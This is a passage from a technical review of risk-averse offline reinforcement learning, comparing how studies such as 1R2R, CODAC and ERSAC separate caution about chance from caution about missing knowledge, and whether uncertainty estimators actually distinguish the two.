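In the currency task, the agent has 100 units of one currency and must convert them all into another before a deadline. The exchange rate starts near 1 and drifts towards 1.5 with random fluctuations. Waiting earns more on average, but the rate may fall and not recover in time. The records come from a policy that converts a random share of the money in one step out of five.

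In the HIV task, the agent sets the doses of two drugs for a simulated patient every 20 days, 50 times in all. Each drug's effectiveness varies randomly, and the reward depends on both the infection and the side effects. The records come from training an agent until it reached about 40% of expert performance.

The table gives scores on a scale from 0 for a random policy to 100 for an expert policy trained to maximise average return. The ranges are standard deviations across five training runs.

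| Agent | Averse to | Currency: worst tenth | Currency: average | HIV: worst tenth | HIV: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1R2R | Both | 64.0 ± 1.9 | 78.8 ± 1.6 | 53.9 ± 0.5 | 73.5 ± 1.9 |
| Single model | Chance | 61.3 ± 3.0 | 80.1 ± 1.9 | 47.3 ± 12.4 | 64.3 ± 17.0 |
| No risk aversion | Neither | 31.4 ± 4.6 | 99.7 ± 1.3 | 41.2 ± 21.9 | 56.7 ± 30.1 |
| RAMBO | Missing knowledge | 28.7 ± 0.8 | 99.6 ± 0.6 | 52.5 ± 1.8 | 73.3 ± 2.1 |

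On currency exchange, aleatoric aversion accounts for almost all of the effect. In the worst tenth, the single-model agent scored about 30 points more than the agent with no aversion, and the full agent scored only 2.7 points more than the single-model agent. With five runs each, the standard error of that 2.7-point difference is about 1.6, so it may be luck. These two agents also averaged about 20 points less than the agent with no aversion, which suggests that they converted their money earlier or more gradually. RAMBO scored much like the agent with no aversion, both on average and in the worst tenth.

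Epistemic aversion probably added so little because the data covered the problem well. The data collected by the random policy included many combinations of time, money and exchange rate. The agent's actions also don't affect the exchange rate, so every record carries information about how it moves, even when the policy converted nothing. This is an inference from the setup, since Rigter and colleagues did not vary the amount of data.

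On HIV treatment, the agents rank in the same order, but the evidence for that ranking is much weaker. The full agent leads the single-model agent by 6.6 points, with a standard error of about 5.5. It leads the agent with no aversion by 12.7 points, with a standard error of about 9.8, and neither lead would be convincing on its own.

When the agent had no aversion, training became unstable in some runs. One failure in five could explain its average and spread, since four scores of 52 and one of −2 would average 41.2, with a standard deviation of about 22. The main benefit of the full method may therefore be that all its runs succeeded. On HIV treatment it raised both the average return and the tail, whereas caution lowered the average on the currency task. RAMBO, which has no aversion to chance, matched the full agent on both measures. Together, these results suggest that reliable training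 mattered more here than avoiding noise. A version of 1R2R averse only to missing knowledge would have tested this directly.

### Robots without noise and robots in the wind

The original D4RL robots are deterministic, so caution can help there only by protecting the agent from errors in its model. The clearest failures were on the Hopper and Walker datasets collected with a random policy. On each dataset, the value estimates diverged in at least one of the five training runs, both with a single model and with an ensemble but no risk aversion. A variant of 1R2R with both an ensemble and risk aversion, which reweights all ten candidates instead of discarding the best, trained successfully and scored 31.8 on Hopper and 8.1 on Walker. On HalfCheetah's random data, all three versions trained successfully and scored between 35 and 39.

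On the datasets that combine medium and expert records, the single-model agent trained on all three robots.

| Robot, medium and expert data | Single model, averse to chance | Ensemble, no aversion |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 73.0 | 87.8 |
| Hopper | 45.8 | 88.6 |
| Walker | 58.2 | Diverged |

The ensemble did better on two of the robots even without an aversion to disagreement among its models. Combining several models can reduce the effect of any one model's mistakes, so replacing the ensemble with one network may have removed this benefit as well as the epistemic aversion. The single-model results therefore probably overstate how much that aversion contributes.

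The contrast with the currency task fits the idea that epistemic caution matters most where the data are sparse. A random policy seldom keeps a Hopper or Walker upright for long, so the data it generates probably contain few examples of good movement. In the currency task, random behaviour covers most of what a good policy needs. But the tasks also differ in many other ways, including the number of state variables.

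Rigter and colleagues conclude that risk aversion alone is enough to keep a policy near its data, but another of their tests qualifies this. On a version of Walker with random gusts of wind, they trained 1R2R only on synthetic experience, without the usual real data. The score in the worst tenth of runs fell from 46.0 to 1.8 on one dataset and from 29.9 to 15.0 on another, and increasing the ensemble to 20 networks did not help. The real data evidently also provides a good deal of protection.

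The windy robot tasks combine real noise with limited data, so they are well suited to separating the two kinds of caution, but Rigter and colleagues did not report results for a single-model version on them. Removing risk aversion from 1R2R lowered the tail score on most of the 12 datasets and caused divergence on three. Even so, 1R2R was not always the best method for avoiding bad runs. On medium and expert data from Walker in strong wind, it scored 10.8 in the worst tenth of runs, while TD3+BC, a risk-neutral method that stays close to the recorded actions, scored 60.2.

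### The agent missing from each study

Between them, the three studies tested all four combinations of caution, but each left out at least one.

| Method | Both | Chance only | Missing knowledge only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O-RAAC | O-RAAC | RAAC | O-D4PG | Not run |
| CODAC | CODAC-C | Not run | CODAC-N | No penalty, on other tasks |
| 1R2R | 1R2R | Single model | Not run | No risk aversion |

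Results from one study cannot stand in for an experiment missing from another, because the methods guard against missing knowledge in different ways. O-RAAC imitates the actions in the dataset, CODAC lowers its estimates for actions that are rare there, and only 1R2R uses disagreement between models. This difference can matter a lot. In the red circle experiment, O-RAAC and CODAC-C took different routes even though they have the same attitude to aleatoric risk.

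All three studies also used the real environment to choose settings. Rigter and colleagues tried six combinations of α and the length of synthetic runs, and kept the one that performed best in the environment for each dataset. On nine of the 12 deterministic datasets, the best combination used the least cautious value, α = 0.9. Ma and colleagues tuned their penalty similarly and list this as a limitation. Armengol Urpí and colleagues kept the version of each policy that had the best CVaR in test runs during training. Someone with only a fixed dataset could not do any of this. The tuning may also hide some of the damage from missing knowledge, because researchers can discard the settings that fail.

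### Different shapes of epistemic caution

*Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Chenreddy and Delage, 2026) addresses only epistemic uncertainty, and its experiments vary both the amount of data and the policy that collected it. It starts from SAC-N, which trains many critics and values each action at the lowest of their estimates. SAC-N takes this minimum separately for each action, although a critic that overrates one action may underrate another. The paper's method, ERSAC, instead builds a set of plausible values for all the actions together and plans for the worst point in that set.

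Suppose four critics value two actions at (8, 2), (2, 8), (6, 6) and (4, 4), and the agent chooses between the actions with a coin flip. ERSAC can use three kinds of set:

- A box takes the lowest value of each action separately. Both are 2, so the coin flip is worth 2. Chenreddy and Delage prove that this is equivalent to SAC-N.
- A convex hull contains the four critics and all blends of them. The critics value the coin flip at 5, 5, 6 and 4, so its worst value is 4.
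- An ellipsoid uses the average of the critics' values for a policy, minus a multiple of their standard deviation. The average here is 5 and the standard deviation is 0.71. The smallest ellipsoid that contains all four critics has a multiple of 1.41, so the coin flip is again worth 4.

If the agent always takes the first action, its value is 2 with the box or the hull and about 1.8 with the ellipsoid. The agent therefore has a reason to mix the two actions with the hull or the ellipsoid, but not with the box. In practice, an ellipsoid that covered 90% of the critics usually did better than one that covered them all, probably because it left out extreme estimates.

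All three sets are meant to produce epistemic aversion. The experiments that varied the data compared only these three forms, and included no agent averse to aleatoric risk and no offline learner without caution.

Chenreddy and Delage collected data with three policies, each trained with a different attitude to risk. The cautious policy weighted bad outcomes nine times as heavily as good ones, the neutral policy weighted them equally, and the risk-seeking policy weighted good outcomes nine times as heavily as bad ones. Each policy took one action in ten at random while collecting data. In one task, a machine wears out over ten stages. The cautious policy replaced it from stage 6, the neutral one from stage 7 and the risk-seeking one from stage 9. The cautious policy's records therefore contain few examples of a badly worn machine, so caution about chance during data collection can leave gaps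 in what an agent learns from the data.

The next table compares the box with the 90% ellipsoid, averaged over the three attitudes. Scores are average returns, scaled so that a random policy scores 0 and an optimal or near-optimal reference policy scores 100. RiverSwim is another small task, and LunarLander involves landing a spacecraft.

| Task | Least data: box | Least data: ellipsoid | 10 times more: box | 10 times more: ellipsoid | 100 times more: box | 100 times more: ellipsoid |
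|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine replacement | 84 | 90 | 97 | 95 | 97 | 97 |
| RiverSwim | 47 | 60 | 96 | 98 | 99 | 100 |
| CartPole | 76 | 79 | 96 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| LunarLander | 69 | 97 | 93 | 101 | 98 | 104 |

The choice of set mattered most with the least data, as we would expect from caution that responds to missing knowledge. With more data, the gap closed almost completely in three tasks and shrank from 28 points to 6 in LunarLander. On machine replacement, the box was slightly ahead with the middle amount of data.

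The risk attitude of the data-collecting policy had a less consistent effect, and cautious data collection did not reliably make the choice of set more important. In RiverSwim with the least data, the ellipsoid raised the score from 37 to 66 with data from the risk-seeking policy, but only from 49 to 52 with data from the cautious one. In LunarLander, the gain was between 26 and 30 points for all three policies.

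Chenreddy and Delage also measured how random each policy was during training in CartPole and LunarLander, and the box consistently produced less random policies than the other sets. The coin-flip example suggests that this is because the box does not reward an agent for spreading its choices over actions whose errors offset one another.

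## Whether the experiments measured two separate quantities

An agent can only penalise its estimate of each uncertainty. If its epistemic estimate also rises with noise, an agent labelled epistemic-averse will avoid noise too, and its policy may match that of an aleatoric-averse agent only because of this error in the estimate. Most of the driving and offline agents used neural networks for these estimates, and each estimate can include some of the other uncertainty.

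### Model errors that look like noise

Many agents use a network that predicts both an average outcome and a variance. Training raises the variance wherever predictions miss the data, whatever caused the miss. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, point out that the learned variance therefore combines two things:

learned variance = true noise variance + (true average − predicted average)²

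Suppose an action always returns 10, but the network is too simple to fit it and predicts 6. The squared error is 16 every time, so the network learns a variance of 16 when the true variance is 0. An agent averse to aleatoric risk would avoid the action as if its return were random.

Jiménez and colleagues found this error in an ensemble of ten networks. Their data followed a curve that oscillated rapidly with almost no noise on the left and was smooth with much more noise on the right. The networks failed to fit the rapid oscillations. In that region they predicted far too much noise and their predictions differed very little, so the ensemble's errors were counted as noise. The same probably happened in 1R2R's single-model ablation on deterministic robots, where any variance the model predicted must have been model error.

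More data does not always correct the mistake. In *Subjective Risk Decomposition*, Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026) trained networks to separate two classes with known true probabilities. With 20,000 examples, networks with only one or two hidden units were more uncertain than those probabilities justified. More data could not remove the excess uncertainty, so it would have looked like noise, but it vanished when the networks were widened. With 200 examples, wide networks were overconfident. An aleatoric-averse agent with a flexible model and little data may therefore be less cautious than its designer intended.

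### Ensemble members that are wrong together

Disagreement among the members of an ensemble cannot reveal an error they all share. It can also miss much of the variation that training on different datasets would cause, because the members of a standard ensemble all train on the same data.

Suppose two networks trained on one dataset predict 5.9 and 6.1, and two trained on a second dataset from the same source predict 7.9 and 8.1. The variance within each pair is 0.01, while the variance between the averages of the pairs is 1. A researcher with only the first dataset would measure a variance of 0.01 and miss almost all of the uncertainty.

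Jiménez and colleagues measured what an ensemble misses by training networks on 20 datasets, with ten random starts for each. They call the resulting spread of predictions the reference distribution. The ensemble's disagreement was smaller than this spread, and so were the epistemic estimates of every other method they tested, including ensembles whose members trained on resampled versions of the data.

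Hoel and colleagues gave each member of their driving ensemble a random half of the experience, which should capture some of the missing variation. But the disagreement between members will then also include noise if their estimates keep shifting with different random rewards, as may have happened with the bootstrap agent in puddle world.

### Noise that looks like disagreement

Simulation can also add noise to the epistemic estimate. An agent estimates the expected cost under each candidate model by averaging a limited number of simulated runs, and these averages differ by chance even if the models are identical.

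Suppose that in each of three models, an action has a cost of 0 or 10 with equal probability. The true epistemic variance is 0 and the true aleatoric variance is 25. The agent simulates two runs in each model and gets 0 and 10 from the first, 10 and 10 from the second, and 0 and 0 from the third. The averages are 5, 10 and 0, so the estimated epistemic variance is 16.7. The variances within the models are 25, 0 and 0, so the estimated aleatoric variance is their average, 8.3. The total is still 25, but the agent counts two thirds of it as epistemic.

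With many models and *N* runs in each, the expected estimate is about:

epistemic estimate = true epistemic variance + aleatoric variance / *N*

This leak can change the agent's choice. Suppose the agent penalises only the epistemic standard deviation, with a weight of 4, and can choose a guaranteed cost of 7 instead of the coin flip.

| Runs per model | False epistemic standard deviation | Penalised cost of the coin flip | Choice |
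|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1 | 9 | Certain cost |
| 100 | 0.5 | 7 | Either |
| 400 | 0.25 | 6 | Coin flip |

A correct epistemic-averse agent would take the coin flip, because its average cost is 5 and there is nothing left to learn about it. With 25 runs per model, the agent instead chooses the certain cost, as an aleatoric-averse agent would, so an experiment comparing the two agents would show no difference.

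Depeweg and colleagues used 25 runs per model, so the formula implies that their agent with β = 4 and γ = 0 behaved roughly as if γ were 0.8. That is small compared with the γ = 4 of their noise-averse agent, so it is unlikely to explain the difference between the two policies. More runs would reduce this error, and subtracting the aleatoric estimate divided by *N* − 1 from the epistemic estimate would remove it on average.

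### Four estimators in reinforcement learning

Charpentier, Senanayake and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangling Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty in Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether estimators behave as the two uncertainties should. They added four estimators to the deep Q-network (DQN), a standard learner that predicts the return from each action:

- Dropout switches off random parts of one network and measures how much the predictions change.
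- An ensemble measures disagreement among separately trained networks.
- Deep kernel learning compares a state's features with learned reference points and becomes less certain far from them.
- PostNet estimates how densely the training data cover a state and becomes less certain where they are sparse.

The tasks were CartPole, LunarLander and Acrobot (swinging up a two-part pendulum). Each result averages five training runs. To create the unfamiliar environment, the researchers replaced every state with random numbers. They also made milder versions by adding noise to the states, actions or transitions.

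Two of the four criteria concern how the epistemic estimate changes. The other two compare agents that choose actions using random draws from either the epistemic or the aleatoric distribution. The table gives the paper's conclusion on each criterion.

| Criterion | Dropout | Ensemble | Deep kernel learning | PostNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epistemic estimate falls during training | No | No | No | Yes |
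| Epistemic draws lead to faster learning than aleatoric draws | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Epistemic estimate is higher in unfamiliar environments | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Epistemic draws work better in changed environments | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

Only PostNet met all four criteria. Deep kernel learning failed both comparisons because it produces a single uncertainty estimate. Dropout and the ensemble each produced two estimates that led to different behaviour, but their epistemic estimates did not fall as the agent learned and were poor at identifying meaningless states.

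The ensemble's failure matters because 1R2R, RAZER and *SENTINEL* all rely on ensembles. But the result may not apply to every ensemble, since the one that Hoel and colleagues trained with random priors did make the truck wait for unfamiliar fast cars.

PostNet's success is also incomplete evidence that it separated the two quantities, because none of the criteria compares the aleatoric estimate with a known amount of noise. The standard versions of CartPole and Acrobot are deterministic, so much of what the networks learned as noise was probably prediction error or the shifting targets of DQN training. Random draws from such an estimate would guide exploration poorly whether or not the estimate measured chance. Charpentier and colleagues also used the draws to explore and act, not to avoid risk, so they did not test a cautious policy.

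### The same network with different inference settings

Depeweg and colleagues checked their split against a reference on two of the small tasks from their data-collection experiment, the one with noise that varied with the input and the one with two branches. Each task had 750 data points.

The researchers used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo as the reference, a slow method that draws samples from the posterior itself. They discarded the first 500,000 samples, drew another 200,000 and kept every tenth. Their faster method fits a simpler distribution to the posterior by minimising a measure of the mismatch between the two. A setting called α (unrelated to the α of CVaR) determines which mismatches count most.

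With α = 1, the faster method split the uncertainty much as the reference did, but with α = 0.5 it no longer did. As α approached 0, which gives the widely used variational Bayes method, the epistemic part vanished. The network's latent variable accounted for more and more of the variation, which was therefore counted as noise.

This could swap the effects of the two penalties. In the earlier example, with an epistemic variance of 9 and an aleatoric variance of 1.67, the epistemic penalty was 12 and the aleatoric one about 5.2. If the network classifies all the variance as aleatoric, the epistemic penalty falls to zero and the aleatoric one rises to about 13.1, even though the data and the penalty weights are unchanged.

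Depeweg and colleagues used α = 1, the better-supported setting, for both machines, but they reported no comparison with the reference on either one. The wind turbine was also a much harder case for the network, with many more state variables and few records. The turbine result favoring noise aversion is therefore less secure than the split on the small problems might suggest.

### How closely the two estimates move together

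If the estimates of epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty rank every situation in the same order, penalising one usually has much the same effect as penalising the other. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, measured how closely the rankings agreed using rank correlation, which is 1 when the orders are the same and 0 when they are unrelated. On ImageNet, a large photograph collection, the correlation was between 0.78 and 0.99 for all 12 methods that split their uncertainty in two. On the smaller CIFAR-10 collection, it was at least 0.93 for 11 of the 12.

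Some of the correlation is real, because ambiguous photographs are rarer in ImageNet, so networks also have more epistemic uncertainty about them. Mucsányi and colleagues estimated that this accounts for a correlation of at most 0.45. They also found two estimates, from different methods, with a correlation of only 0.15. One was an ordinary classifier's uncertainty, and the other was the distance between a photograph's features and those of the training photographs. The distance measure had an advantage, because the researchers had tuned it on the same kind of corrupted photographs that they used to test it. Its lead disappeared when the corruption was stronger.

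*A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk* (Wizgall, Tirpitz et al., 2026), a later benchmark co-written by Mucsányi, found a milder problem. It used inputs from 13 real datasets but generated the outputs from known noise and a known distribution over possible functions, so both true uncertainties could be calculated and compared with the estimates of 17 methods. The true uncertainties already had an average rank correlation of 0.42 with each other.

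For most methods, the correlation between the estimates of epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty was between 0.33 and 0.57. For an ensemble of neural networks, it was 0.36, slightly below the true correlation. For one method based on decision trees, it was 1.00, so the two estimates gave the same information about which inputs were more uncertain.

The epistemic and aleatoric estimates can have a low correlation with each other even if both are wrong. Wizgall and colleagues compared the estimates with the true values and found correlations of 0.16 to 0.69 for epistemic uncertainty and 0.42 to 0.86 for aleatoric uncertainty. Every method's epistemic estimate followed the spread of plausible functions more closely than it followed a measure that also included the method's own error. Jiménez and colleagues describe the same failure to account for this error.

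The benchmark also casts doubt on testing epistemic estimates with unfamiliar inputs. The researchers trained each method on white wines and tested whether its epistemic estimate was higher for red ones. Most red wines lie far from the white ones in their chemical measurements, and the best methods in the main benchmark told the two apart almost perfectly. When the researchers kept only red and white wines at similar distances from the training data, those methods did little better than chance and ensembles did best. The random states used by Charpentier and colleagues may likewise have tested mainly whether an estimator detects distance from its training data.

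Neither benchmark included an agent. Wizgall and colleagues' benchmark is closer to the work on cautious policies because its models predict numbers, as models of returns and next states do. But a reinforcement learner trains on targets that come partly from its own predictions, which may link its epistemic and aleatoric estimates more closely than either benchmark would show.

### Whether the distinction depends on the model

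Some researchers think the distinction itself is the problem. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) argues that the boundary between chance and ignorance is the point where an analyst chooses to stop refining a model, not a property of the world. *A Structured Review of Literature on Uncertainty in Machine Learning & Deep Learning* (2024) notes that adding an input feature to separate overlapping classes also raises epistemic uncertainty, because it spreads the same data over a larger space with more empty regions.

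The truck at the blind crossing could show the same effect. Seeing an approaching car's indicator would remove much of the noise about where the car will go, but the truck would need more experience to learn what the indicator means.

*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* argues that two categories are too few. How much uncertainty more data will remove depends on the decision being made, how the model learns and how the data is collected. The usual formulas only estimate this amount from a finite dataset, and the estimate can be far off. On this view, the high correlations in the benchmarks result from estimation error.

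The definitions can also conflict. Young proves that epistemic uncertainty cannot always be both the disagreement among candidate models and the part of the uncertainty that disappears with more training data. When data from one region give no information about another, all the uncertainty is epistemic under the first definition and none is under the second. The blog post *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy* collects other contradictions among popular definitions.

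Sale and colleagues (2026) defend the distinction. They write, in a passage that Alamri and colleagues quote, that its alleged failures are "better understood as flaws of particular mathematical frameworks". Alamri and colleagues take an intermediate position. They would ask which resource would reduce uncertainty, such as more data, more computation or a more flexible model, rather than whether it is reducible.

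For experiments on caution, the defence seems largely right. Once a researcher has fixed the candidate models and what the agent can observe, the law of total variance splits the variance in exactly one way, and Wizgall and colleagues show that the true values can be calculated in a suitable test. The objection is stronger for comparisons between studies. Disagreement among the critic networks in the bus experiments and disagreement among the transition models in 1R2R may both be called "epistemic" without measuring the same thing, and Zhang and colleagues concede that their own results do not establish a split between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty.

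### Reading a null result

Suppose an agent averse to aleatoric risk and an agent averse to epistemic risk follow the same policy in an experiment. The type of risk aversion may not matter in that task, perhaps because the noisy actions are also the unfamiliar ones. Or it may matter, but the estimator gave both agents nearly the same penalty. Readers can't tell which explanation is right from the agents' scores alone.

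A ground-truth check can. It takes the idea of comparing estimates with known uncertainties from Wizgall and colleagues and applies it to the agent's own task. In a simulator, it could work as follows:

1. Restart the simulator many times from the same state with the same policy. The variance of the returns is the true aleatoric uncertainty.
2. Collect many new datasets of the same size and retrain the models on each, with several random starts. The spread of their average predictions approximates the epistemic uncertainty, as in the reference distribution. The gap between those predictions and the simulator's average return reveals any error that the models share.
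3. Compare these values with the agent's estimates in the states where its choice matters.
4. Replace the estimates with the measured values and plan again with each penalty.

If the two agents still choose the same policy after the last step, the task does not separate the two kinds of caution at those penalty strengths. If their policies differ, the estimator had hidden the difference. In the coin-flip example, the measured epistemic variance would be 0, so the epistemic-averse agent would switch to the coin flip and the aleatoric-averse agent would keep paying 7.

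An easier version of the test varies the noise and the amount of data separately. Adding data should lower the epistemic estimate and leave a good aleatoric estimate roughly unchanged. Adding noise is less informative because it should raise both estimates, since a noisy average takes more data to learn.

Checking whether an experiment measured two separate quantities also matters when the two agents follow different policies. The policies may differ only because one estimate is larger than the other, or because one of the estimates contains model error.

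In puddle world, the full check could show why the bootstrap agent went around the noisy block. If retraining on new datasets gave nearly the same average value for the block each time, the bootstrap penalty must have been responding to noise. If the average value varied widely, the agent's uncertainty about it was justified.
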